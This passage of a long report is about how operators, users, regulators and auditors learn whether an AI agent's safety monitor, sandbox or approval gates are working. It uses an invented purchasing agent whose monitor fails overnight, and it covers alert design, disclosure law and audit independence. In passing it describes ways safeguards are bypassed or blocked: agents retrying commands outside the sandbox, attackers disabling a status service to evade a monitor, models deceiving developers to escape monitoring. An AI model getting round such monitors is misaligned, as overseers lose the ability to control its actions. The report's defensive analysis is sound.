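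5. **Record the correction.** The company adds new entries that refer to the original one and leaves the original unchanged. *AI-Auth* also requires logs to include revocations, the steps taken in response and their cause.

For the payment, the log might then contain these entries:

| Written at | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | Payment sent; monitor in force |
| 02:34 | Correction to the 02:10 entry: monitor off, no review. Bank notified at 02:31 |
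| 02:50 | Bank confirms that it has put the payment on hold |
| 08:15 | Manager finds the payment correct and asks the bank to release it |

An old status list cannot replace these entries, because revoking a status changes only later lists. Looker and colleagues describe an optional feature that lets a recipient request the list for an earlier time, though they generally advise against offering it, for privacy reasons. An auditor who requested the list for 02:10 would receive the one that was current then, with the monitor still marked as valid.

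The company may also have to revise its correction. If it later finds that the monitor had been skipping emails since midnight, it must identify more actions and notify more suppliers. A serious gap may require a report to regulators.

### What an agent should do when its status is unknown

A safeguard's status can become unknown even though the safeguard still works, for example because the status page has crashed or a test result is late. The company has to decide in advance what the agent may do while the status is unknown, because nobody may be available to decide when it happens. The main options are for the agent to stop, continue with reduced permissions, or continue with a warning.

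Stopping gives the most protection, and the company does not have to predict which actions are dangerous. Stopping also fits Sharif's rule that a service should deny a request unless something explicitly allows it. But it can do harm too, for example if the agent has canceled an order with one supplier and not yet placed the replacement. For an agent that controls the cooling of a medicine store, a sudden stop could be worse than an unreviewed action. If the monitor's checks raise one false alarm a day that takes half an hour to clear, the purchasing agent loses about 20 of its 960 daily actions. Staff annoyed by these interruptions may turn the rule off. An attacker could also stop the agent just by blocking its status service.

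With reduced permissions, the agent keeps doing work that is easy to reverse. The purchasing agent could compare prices and draft emails, while its payments and outgoing emails waited. If this had applied throughout the three-hour gap, 36 actions would have waited and up to 84 internal steps could have continued, though some of those steps, such as changing a supplier's account number, would also have had to wait. The payment and email tools should enforce these limits, because a malfunctioning agent may not follow an instruction to limit itself. When the monitor is back, it should review the waiting actions before the tools release them, since prices or stock may have changed.

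Continuing with a warning avoids interruptions and lets each recipient decide how much risk to accept. It may be the best choice when stopping is dangerous, or when recipients have clear rules for an unknown status, such as asking a person to confirm large orders. But the warning protects nobody if the recipient's software ignores it. An attacker could also avoid the monitor by blocking the status service, because the agent would carry on.

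Reduced permissions seem the best default for the purchasing agent, because delaying a payment by a few hours usually does little harm, while a mistaken transfer can be hard to recover. The company should still set a time limit, perhaps 15 minutes, after which the system alerts the person on duty. The default for the medicine store should probably be to keep the cooling running, block any change to its temperature settings and call someone immediately.

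## Showing the status to users

Someone called at night about an agent has to understand within seconds what has failed and what to do. Today's coding and browser agents are not designed for this. Their status indicators mostly remind users of a setting they chose.

### What current products show

Claude Code's status bar shows "bypass permissions on" when the user has turned off approval prompts. In Manual mode, where the agent asks before most actions, it shows "manual mode on" in gray. The first time someone starts a session with bypassing enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does. Anthropic says the dialog does not appear in later sessions.

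Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a similar arrangement in VS Code. The user picks "Allow all" from a menu in the chat box and sees a warning only the first time. Some users get this level without picking it, because sessions that run in a separate working copy of a project always use it. In Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers a browser agent, the equivalent choice is "Skip all approvals", formerly "Act without asking". The new name is better, because users can see from it which safeguard is missing.

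Turning off approval prompts can affect the sandbox differently in different products. In VS Code, the sandbox, if switched on, still restricts terminal commands under "Allow all". In Claude Code, the agent can by default retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode the retry needs no approval. Codex has a setting that removes both the sandbox and approvals, which OpenAI describes as "No sandbox; no approvals (not recommended)" and labels "Elevated Risk".

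OpenAI uses the "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of features in several products. According to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), a feature will lose its label once safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. The label therefore describes a type of feature, and it would not change if a safeguard failed.

These signs appear on the screen of the person running the agent, so a supplier who receives the agent's email doesn't see them. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators stop employees from skipping prompts in its Copilot agent, and Claude Code has a similar one. Codex can also report its sandbox and approval settings to a company's monitoring system at the start of each conversation, but this is off by default.

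Claude Code passes on the status in one case. A session that bypasses prompts normally holds messages from the user's other sessions until the user approves them, but it accepts a message without approval if the sending session reports that it also bypasses prompts. This works only between one user's sessions, and the status is self-reported.

Status indicators can also disappear. Google's *Gemini CLI settings (`/settings` command)* includes an option to hide the sandbox indicator. A user of Cursor, another coding agent, reported in *Cursor CLI custom statusLine replaces native footer and cannot preserve Auto-review state* that adding a custom status line removed the indicator for automatic review. Another Cursor user complained in *Make sandbox vs. non-sandbox command execution unmistakable* that the sandbox indicator was tiny before a command ran and absent afterward. The user asked for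 a red or gray frame that stays on each command. The two Cursor complaints are single reports, so they don't show how common these problems are.

Claude Code provides an especially clear example of how a missing notice can be ambiguous. Even in bypass mode, it normally asks before deleting something like the user's whole home folder. Users can turn off this prompt too, and Claude Code then prints a notice at startup, but some apps built on it don't display the notice. Anthropic warns that "a missing line doesn't mean the prompt is on".

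### What people do when a sign disappears

Browser makers have studied this problem for about twenty years. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary online banking in a laboratory. When the researchers removed the signs of a secure connection, no participant withheld a password. When they later replaced the password page with a warning page, 30 of 57 participants still entered their passwords, so the warning stopped many more people than the missing signs did, but fewer than half.

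The largest test concerned extended-validation certificates, which companies get only after days or weeks of identity checks. Browsers used to show a certified company's legal name beside the web address. A fake site could not easily get the same name, so visitors were supposed to be suspicious when it was missing.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of showing a website's company name in the browser. For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the name from a random 1% of users of Chrome's standard version and kept it for another 1%. Each group included millions of browsers. Both groups still saw a padlock.

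| On sites with these certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended with closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved credit cards used when offered | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Downloads, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Site information panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. People who saw the name opened the panel more often, perhaps because they were curious or clicked the large name by accident, but they were less likely to do anything once it was open. The researchers also examined each of the 20 most popular of these sites. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found a clear drop in visits at only one.

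The sites in this test were genuine and looked normal, so the result doesn't show what people would do if something else seemed wrong. The test also couldn't detect subtler reactions, such as using a throwaway password. But a survey by the same team had a similar result. The team showed 1,242 people in the US and UK a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC, in some cases with the wrong country code beside the company name. The code made no significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in. One participant wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit."

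Hunt recounts in *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong* that by August 2019, Google and Mozilla had announced that Chrome and Firefox would stop displaying the name.

The word "monitored" on a purchase order resembles that company name. If the invented company had left "monitored" off the 02:10 order, a person at the supplier would probably have processed the order as usual. Software can check for the word every time, but people need a separate sign that marks the unsafe state.

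Warnings that interrupt users have a better record than those that don't. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, sent 60 participants fake phishing emails. Of those who saw a warning that blocked the page, 79% heeded it, while only one participant heeded a warning that didn't block it. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malware and phishing, but 70% of its warnings about faulty certificates. How well a full-page warning works therefore depends on its design and on how often such warnings turn out to be unimportant.

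### From "Secure" to "Not secure"

Until 2018, Chrome displayed the word "Secure" beside the address of any site with an encrypted connection. That made sense when encryption was unusual. As encryption became normal, Google switched to marking the sites that lacked it. In July 2018 Chrome began to label unencrypted sites "Not secure", and that September it dropped "Secure" and kept a plain padlock. Thompson and colleagues compare the "Not secure" label to a "check engine" light in a car, and the "Secure" label to an "engine OK" light.

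Google replaced Chrome's padlock icon in 2023, after finding that only 11% of people in a study understood precisely what it meant. Many took it as a sign that the site was trustworthy, when it showed only that the connection was encrypted. Users may make a similar mistake with the label "Monitored" and take it to mean that the action was correct.

Marking just the unsafe state works only if that state is rare and the display can detect it reliably. With AI agents, often neither condition holds. Experienced Claude Code users turn on full automatic approval in more than 40% of sessions, so they would soon stop noticing a red banner that appeared in every one of those sessions. A browser can always detect whether its connection is encrypted, but at 02:10 the purchasing company did not know that its monitor had failed, so its dashboard would have shown no warning.

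A display for the agent's own manager should show a prominent warning for the unsafe state and an unobtrusive line with a time for the safe state, such as "Monitor passed its test at 01:30". This line gives only the past test result, not the monitor's current state. When the result expires, the line should change to "unknown".

### When unmarked items look safe

Partial marking creates another problem because it can make unmarked items seem more accurate. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines and left others unmarked. In their first experiment, with 5,271 people recruited online, the warnings made the marked headlines seem less accurate and the unmarked ones more accurate.

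The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The table gives the share of false headlines they chose.

| What participants saw | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without a mark |
|---|---|---|
| No marks at all | – | 29.8% |
| "False" on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| The same, plus "true" on some true headlines | 13.7% | 26.9% |

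When only warnings appeared, people could assume an unmarked headline had passed a check. Adding "true" marks made it clear that unmarked headlines might not have been checked, and the effect disappeared.

Not every study finds this effect. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with about 3,000 people and found that warnings did not change how accurate unmarked headlines seemed. But a study of browsers suggests that the risk extends beyond news. Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007) had 27 people judge whether websites were genuine. Those who had read a help file about the browser's security features were more likely to accept both real and fake sites when no phishing warning appeared.

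A supplier could underestimate the chance that an unmarked order is unmonitored if it thinks warnings are more common than they are. Suppose 10 of every 100 orders from agents are unmonitored, and the supplier believes that 9 of those 10 carry a warning. It would then expect 1 of the 91 unmarked orders to be unmonitored, or about 1%. If only 5 of the 10 carry a warning, the true figure is 5 in 95, or about 5%, which is almost five times what the supplier expects.

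Orders passing between companies should carry a mark whether or not the agent is overseen. If an order has no mark, the supplier's software should display "no status given", because a blank space is too easy to read as approval. For media, Young and colleagues suggest that public tools show only high-confidence provenance results, or clearly separate any weaker ones they include. Suppliers' software should likewise not give an operator's own statement the same badge as a signed review.

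### When a change should interrupt someone

A warning that interrupts people works only if it is fairly rare. Control room staff learned this when they moved from wall panels to computers. Each alarm on a panel needed wiring and space, and adding one often meant removing another. Adding an alarm on a computer took almost no work or space, so engineers set them out of habit and usually added another after each mistake.

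On July 24, 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. The UK's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or about 25 a minute. Most of the plant's alarms had high priority, so priority did not help the operators choose which to handle first. An industry guideline, EEMUA 191, now recommends that alarms average no more than about one every ten minutes in normal operation, and that every alarm require a response from the operator.

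An agent's manager has other work and needs sleep, so her limit should be far lower. Interrupting her is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* × *t* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is correct, *h* is the expected loss per hour that she could prevent, *t* is the number of hours until she would otherwise look, and *C* is the cost of disturbing her.

Suppose one in 500 unmonitored payments contains an error that the monitor would have caught and that would cost the invented company $10,000. At two payments an hour, *h* is $40. She would next look at 08:00, five and a half hours after the alarm, so waking her for a correct alarm saves about $220 on average. If waking her costs the equivalent of $100, the company should wake her when the alarm is more likely than not to be correct.

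Many alarms would not meet that standard. If the company checks the monitor every five minutes and raises an alarm after two missed checks, it might get a false alarm every 35 days. If the monitor really fails twice a year, only about one alarm in six is correct, and waking her is worth $37. The company can improve these odds by sending the monitor a fake payment after the missed checks and calling her only if that test fails too.

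If software puts payments on hold as soon as the monitor fails, *h* drops to the harm done by the delay, which is close to zero for printer paper, so she can sleep until morning. The figures are invented, and they leave out the possibility that a thief disabled the monitor, which would make *h* much larger. But the formula supports a usable rule. A change should interrupt someone only if that person can do something useful about it and waiting until they next look would do more harm than the interruption. Other changes should be visible without interrupting anyone.

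| Change | What the manager gets |
|---|---|
| Monitor off, payments still going out | A call or loud alert |
| Monitor off, payments on hold | A banner, and an alert only if a payment is due before morning |
| Monitor's status unknown for a few minutes | A change on the screen |
| Monitor's status unknown for 15 minutes, payments still going out | A call or loud alert |
| Monitor an hour behind on emails | A change on the screen |
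| Monitor working again | A change on the screen |

One fault should produce one alert. If 50 agents share a monitor, their manager needs a single message with the number of agents affected.

An alert also needs a safe outcome if nobody responds. When Claude Code asks about a dangerous deletion in bypass mode, it starts a two-minute countdown in the terminal and denies the command if the user doesn't answer in time. After three unanswered prompts, it stops asking and immediately denies further deletions of this kind.

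### The experiment that is missing

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested how people respond to statements about an AI agent's oversight. The browser and headline studies are the best available substitutes, but their participants were mostly members of the public with little at stake. A supplier's clerk who handles orders all day may learn what a mark means, but may also stop noticing it.

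A suitable experiment would ask people who process orders for a living to decide whether to ship, hold or query a series of orders from agents. Researchers would randomly assign them to see one of five versions:

- no status on any order
- "monitored" on monitored orders only
- "not monitored" on some unmonitored orders only
- both marks, with "no status given" on the rest
- both marks, with the time of the last test

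A few orders would contain errors, including some truthfully marked "monitored". The main measure would be how often participants hold an unmonitored order. Researchers would also need to measure how many errors participants miss in monitored and unmarked orders, because a reassuring mark could make people less careful.

The experiment would need about 850 people per version, if each made one decision, to detect an effect as large as the one for unmarked headlines, a rise from 29.8% to 36.2%. It would need fewer people if each made several decisions. Unmonitored orders should be rare, as they would be at work, and participants' pay should depend on their decisions. Schechter and colleagues found that people playing a role behaved less securely than people using their own bank accounts.

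The makers of coding agents could run a field test more easily. They could show random groups of users different signs for bypass mode, as Google did with company names, and compare how often users leave the mode or stop a harmful command.

### A display for 02:31

In the invented example, the company knows at 02:31 that the monitor is off, and the agent can still send payments. By the rule above, the system should wake the manager. The alert goes to her phone's lock screen, because she is not looking at the dashboard:

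> **No one is checking the purchasing agent's payments or emails. It is still sending them.**
>
> If you don't answer, we will hold both at 02:36.
>
> [Hold them now] [Keep sending]

The message begins with the consequence and leaves out "Action monitor 1.8", which would mean little to someone who has just woken up. She has one decision to make. If she sleeps through the message, the system holds the payments and emails anyway, and the agent keeps comparing prices. At two payments an hour, waiting five minutes before the hold would let another payment through on about one night in six. "Keep sending" should last at most an hour before the system prompts her again, since she may fall asleep after pressing it.

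The dashboard has room for more detail.

| Place | Text |
|---|---|
| Banner across the top, replacing the green light | Purchasing agent NOT MONITORED. Last review 01:59. |
| Under the banner | 1 payment and 5 emails went out with a false "monitored" mark. We notified the bank at 02:31. |
| Beside the 02:10 payment | Not reviewed. Check the amount and account number. |
| Beside the "pay" control | Payments stop at 02:36. [Hold them now] |

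The banner should use words as well as color, because about one man in twelve has some form of color blindness. Pressing a button silences the phone, but the banner's warning stays until the monitor passes a test. The mark beside the 02:10 payment stays even after the test, so she can still find the payment in the morning. When the monitor returns at 05:00, the banner changes to "Monitored again. Last test passed 05:00", and the phone stays quiet. By then about 29 payments and emails would be waiting for the monitor's review.

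A designer should test the wording before the company relies on it. People who do similar work could see the phone alert for five seconds and then answer three questions: what is wrong, whether the agent can still pay, and what happens if they do nothing. Half would see a technical version instead, such as "Action monitor 1.8: health check failed". With about 80 people per version, the test would probably detect an increase in correct answers from 60% to 80%.

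The company should also run its stop-button drill at night, on the manager's own phone, and check whether she chooses the option she intended. Over the following months, it should count the alerts she gets and how many led her to act. If most didn't, it should replace some of them with changes on the screen.

The test should also include a quiet screen with an old result, such as "Status unknown. Last test passed 23:30" shown at 02:10. If the person being tested glances at it and says the agent is monitored, the word "unknown" is not prominent enough.

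## Reporting the status to regulators and the public

The manager at the invented company learns at 02:31 that nothing is monitoring her agent. A regulator, or a customer choosing between two purchasing agents, might never find out. Regulators and customers depend on the documents that developers publish and on what the law requires companies to report.

### What a system card can report

A system card is a document, usually published at release, in which a developer describes an AI system, its safeguards and its safety test results. OpenAI's July 2025 card for ChatGPT Agent covers the whole agent, not just the model inside it. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI tested how well the agent follows usage policies and resists attempts to get around its rules, how often it invents facts, and whether it could help someone launch a cyberattack or build a weapon. The agent asks for approval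 before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout, and it works in a virtual computer with limited network access.

These test results apply to the version that OpenAI tested and cannot show whether the approval step worked on a given day. The description of the safeguards can also go out of date. When Anthropic changed the default starting mode for some automated Claude Code runs, any document that gave the old default became wrong.

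A card is still useful for facts that change slowly. If the invented purchasing agent's developer published one, it might include these entries:

| What the card can report | Example entry | What the bank still would not know at 02:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards exist | A monitor reviews every action; there is no approval gate | Whether the monitor is working |
| Their defaults | The monitor is on after installation | Whether this company left it on |
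| Who can turn them off | The customer's administrators, but not the agent | Whether an administrator has done so |
| How the developer announces changes | A dated notice 30 days before any default changes | Whether something has failed without notice |

The developer writes the card, but the operator controls many of the settings. When a business creates a HubSpot Breeze agent, for example, the agent's actions require approval by default, though agents that start automatically can run without approval. HubSpot could publish the default, but only the business could report which setting it chose.

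### What developers have disclosed

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, has 45 fields of information on each of its 30 agents. The researchers used public information and corrections from developers, and did not test the agents. Eight of the fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with about 8% of the other 1,110 entries.

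| What the researchers found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Documentation of a sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Documentation of a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| A system card specific to the agent | 4 |

Business agents, the group closest to the purchasing agent, had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat agents. The number of system cards depends partly on what qualifies as one. The paper lists agent-specific cards for ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, but elsewhere reports only two dedicated cards.

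The Index uses "None" when the researchers confirmed that a safeguard does not exist and "None found" when they found no public information about it, so a safeguard marked "None found" may still exist. At least nine agents therefore have a sandbox, and the true number could be much higher. A status record would list "None found" as "unknown". Even a documented sandbox can be off in a particular session.

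The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries and fill in gaps. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 made substantive comments.

The AI Agent Index's data stop at December 31, 2025, and its *Further Details* page still describes that snapshot. Nobody seems to have published a later count of the same fields. Shi and DiFranzo's 2026 review of 63 sources also found large gaps, but it examined different features, so we can't compare the two studies to tell whether disclosure has improved.

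### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main AI rules in the European Union and the United States seem to include no general duty to report that an agent's safeguard is off. Most of their duties concern harm, the design of a system, or the fact that it is an AI.

| Rule | Applies from | Must anyone reveal that a safeguard is off? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12: automatic logs | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | No, though an authority can ask for the logs |
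| Article 13: information for deployers | The same dates | No; it covers the system's design |
| Articles 14 and 26: human oversight | The same dates | Only if the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk |
| Article 50: disclosure of AI use | August 2, 2026 | No |
| Article 73: serious incidents | August 2, 2026, though few systems are likely to be affected before December 2027 | Only if the failure leads to serious harm |
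| California's frontier AI law | January 1, 2026 | Only in extreme cases |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Only in extreme cases |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Deadlines of December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027 | Not under the commitments reported so far |

The AI Act's duties on logging and oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. These include the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I, citing late technical standards and a heavier burden than expected. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent that buys printer paper is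 probably not high-risk, so the invented company would not have these duties even in 2028.

If a company uses an agent to screen job applicants, the system would have to keep automatic logs, for at least six months according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The developer would have to give the company instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", in the words of RGPD's *Article 13*. Article 13 gives job applicants no right to see these instructions. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. Zhao explains that these people must be able to understand the system's limitations and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

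Article 26 comes closest to requiring deployers to report an unsafe state before it causes harm. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A failed monitor might give the deployer such a reason. The deployer could object that running the agent without its monitor was not use as instructed, but it would then be admitting that it breached its duty to follow the instructions.

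Article 50 already applies, and to many more systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain its scope and mention AI agents as well as chatbots. The article requires that people who deal directly with an AI be told so and that AI-generated content carry a machine-readable mark. Systems on the market before August had until December 2 to add the mark. If the purchasing agent wrote to a person at a supplier, its disclosure would be the same at 01:50 and at 02:10.

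One disclosure duty in Article 50 depends on oversight. According to the European Commission, deployers must disclose that text on matters of public interest is AI-generated if they publish it without human review or editorial control. Suppose an editor normally reviews an agent's news articles, and one night the review step fails. The website would have to label that night's articles as AI-generated, but it would not have to explain that the review had failed.

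Regulators can also ask companies about an agent's oversight status. When one company develops both a general-purpose model and the agent built on it, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises the agent. Under the new regulation, the office can demand access and explanations, order the company to keep data, inspect its premises and appoint outside auditors. It can fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers, even if the company did not have to answer. A developer could therefore be fined for falsely telling the office that its monitor was working, but usually not for saying nothing until asked. These powers do not extend to a separate company that only uses the agent.

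The duty to report serious incidents arises after a malfunction has led to harm such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Sources disagree on when the duty takes effect. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates for high-risk systems. The difference probably matters little, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

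Deployers that identify a serious incident must inform the provider immediately. Under draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Until the authorities have been informed, nobody may alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This could conflict with a quick repair, so an operator should copy a failed monitor's logs and settings before restarting it.

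In the United States, California and New York regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and forbids materially false statements about whether they follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts as such an incident if it happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but a monitor crash alone would not.

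New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Neither law would apply to the invented company, because it did not develop the model.

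The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines alone don't require companies to report failed safeguards to their auditors, but the standards could.

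### A documentation standard that leaves out safeguards

A common format would make developers' documents easier to compare. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) propose one in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has templates for datasets and models, but leaves whole AI systems "to future work" because documentation practices for them are less mature.

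The draft defines a model narrowly, as its architecture and parameters, which excludes even a program that screens the model's output for dangerous content. A developer could therefore complete the model template without describing the agent's monitor, gates or sandbox. NIST has not found a principled way to include some of these components without covering the entire system, and it asked reviewers for suggestions. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center, a US civil-liberties group, also objected that the project treated governance as out of scope.

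The draft's advice on keeping documents current would also suit safeguards. A document presented as current should match the latest version of the model. If the developer adds information after release, such as monitoring results, the document should show when it was last updated and what period the information covers. For example, a quarterly report on an agent could give the hours the agent's monitor was off between July and September.

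Use of the standard would be voluntary. The word "shall" in the draft binds only organizations that claim to conform. NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 16. It will use them in a revision that may be final, then submit the document to the committees that write international standards.

### How independent is the auditor?

The accord's outside auditors could check what developers report, but an outside auditor can still depend on the company it audits. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

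| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could falsify the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent, its operator or its provider |
| 1 | Another team in the same organization | Some tools, guardrails or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or provider |
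| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, but only before the record is fixed |
| 3 | Someone appointed and paid by a third party, with enforceable access | No AI components, and it gets its data separately | Only someone who defeats the protected hardware |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a developer does not disclose which models and tools it uses, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1, so missing information never counts as evidence of independence. A named person must sign the audit opinion, even if AI did much of the work.

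Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an agent that checks purchase orders, invoices and receipts. In one case, an internal audit team rechecks its work with a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's ordinary logs. The grades are 1, 0 and 1, so the overall grade is 0. Their model assumes that each agent misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses have a cause the two agents share. When the first agent misses a fault, the second then catches it only 9.9% of the time. If the team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, the chance that the audit reveals the fault is

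0.6 × 0.099 ≈ 0.059

or about 6%. This applies to faults that leave a trace in ordinary logs, such as a duplicate invoice with a changed payee. The audit would reveal none of the cases where an operator rewrote the log.

Hiring an outside firm helps little if the firm uses the same model family as the developer. With tamper-evident records, such a firm would find 90% of rewritten logs but only about 9% of the other faults. An internal team with different AI tools, a rule-based checker and hardware-backed records would find at least 52% of each type of fault. The accord's auditors may therefore add less than expected if they use the developer's own models for their checks.

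Adding more AI auditors does not solve this. If *n* auditors' misses have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were rating AI outputs, so the figure for audits may differ.

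The percentages for the purchasing case come from assumed values, and nobody has tested them on real audits. When Ghanem and Al-Bander tried other assumptions, the internal team's 6% ranged from 2% to 16%. The overall grade can also mislead, because the internal team with different tools gets only a 1 but does better in the model than an audit graded 2 in all three respects. An auditor should therefore publish all three grades.

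Existing rules mostly address who controls the auditor. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but its definition of independence does not cover shared AI models or the quality of the evidence. The city also does not require employers to disclose a failed safeguard. Even an audit with top grades covers only the records the auditor examined, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also want each important record to include a statement of what it covers and leaves out.

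### Voluntary or mandatory reporting

Supporters of voluntary reporting can point out that nobody yet knows the best format. NIST considers documentation of whole systems too immature to standardize, and a law written now might require the wrong fields for years. Voluntary schemes are easier to change and cost small companies less. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that buyers and insurers could use the delay in the EU's rules to start comparing audits by their grades.

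Companies may also be more candid when a report does not lead to punishment. In US aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a program run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. A strict duty to report every failed safeguard could make companies less candid. A company that tests its monitor every hour will find more failures to report than one that never tests, so it might look worse.

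The Index is the best evidence against relying on voluntary reports, which Staufer and colleagues conclude from it are insufficient. They also conclude that structured requirements may be needed. Companies with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to describe them, and a supplier that receives an agent's order usually has no contract with the agent's developer, so it cannot require the developer to disclose them. Mandatory reports could also reveal patterns that no single company can detect, such as a monitoring service failing for many customers on the same night. However, the Index does not show that a legal duty would produce accurate reports, and companies cannot report failures they have not detected.

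Regulators can require companies to report safety problems even when no harm has occurred. US nuclear plants must notify the NRC within eight hours of discovering certain conditions that could have prevented a safety system from working, and follow up in writing within 60 days. But the country has fewer than a hundred reactors, while some companies run thousands of agents. If companies had to report every brief failure, regulators would probably receive far more reports than they could read.

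A mixed system seems best. Regulators could require developers to publish facts that change slowly, such as which safeguards exist and who can turn them off, because these take little work to report. Operators could report serious gaps promptly and the rest in a yearly summary. Until there is evidence on which gaps matter most, regulators could focus on agents that move money or control equipment.

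Like the status record, the summary should break actions down by type. If the purchasing agent's monitor failed for three hours twice in a year, it would still cover 99.93% of the agent's roughly 350,000 actions. That figure alone would not show that 12 of the unmonitored actions were payments. The summary should also give the longest gap, how long the company took to detect each failure, and the number of payments the agent made after the company knew the monitor was off.

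## Deciding who may see the status

At 02:31 the invented company knows that nothing is reviewing its purchasing agent's payments, and it could post that fact on a public web page. This would help the bank and the suppliers, but it would also help anyone planning to send the agent a fake invoice. Oversight records can also expose people's private business, and a company that expects to be punished for a bad entry may stop keeping honest records.

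### Telling partners without telling thieves

A public "monitor off" sign would help a thief most while the agent can still make payments. A public archive of past gaps in monitoring could also help. If the company always takes the monitor down for updates at 02:00 on the first Sunday of the month, anyone reading the archive can predict the next gap.

A vague message, such as "service degraded", reveals less, but a supplier could not use it to decide whether to ship. Saying nothing leaves the supplier relying on a false status, and a thief might still learn of the failure from a dishonest employee.

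The company can avoid most of this conflict by putting payments on hold before it tells the suppliers. News that the monitor is down is much less useful to a thief once the hold begins, because the agent cannot pay a fake invoice until the monitor is back. The company should still tell the bank at 02:31, since the bank may be able to stop the 02:10 payment. The suppliers can wait five minutes, until the hold begins at 02:36. Similarly, security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and publish the details later, often after 90 days, so that the maker has time to fix it.

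Suppliers are a harder case than the bank because a dishonest one could pad its next invoice if it knew the monitor was off. Each supplier should therefore learn only whether anything reviewed its own orders. It could then work out that the monitor was off at a particular moment, but not whether the monitor is still off.

How much the company can safely share also depends on the rules that bind the recipient. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where several organizations' agents work under agreed rules from the open internet, where no central authority governs them. A bank can sign an agreement not to pass the information on. If the agent has just found a seller online, no such agreement exists, so the company should send the seller only the status of its own order.

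### What the records reveal about people

Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. Agents may be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through the company that runs them. That company or a government could abuse this access.

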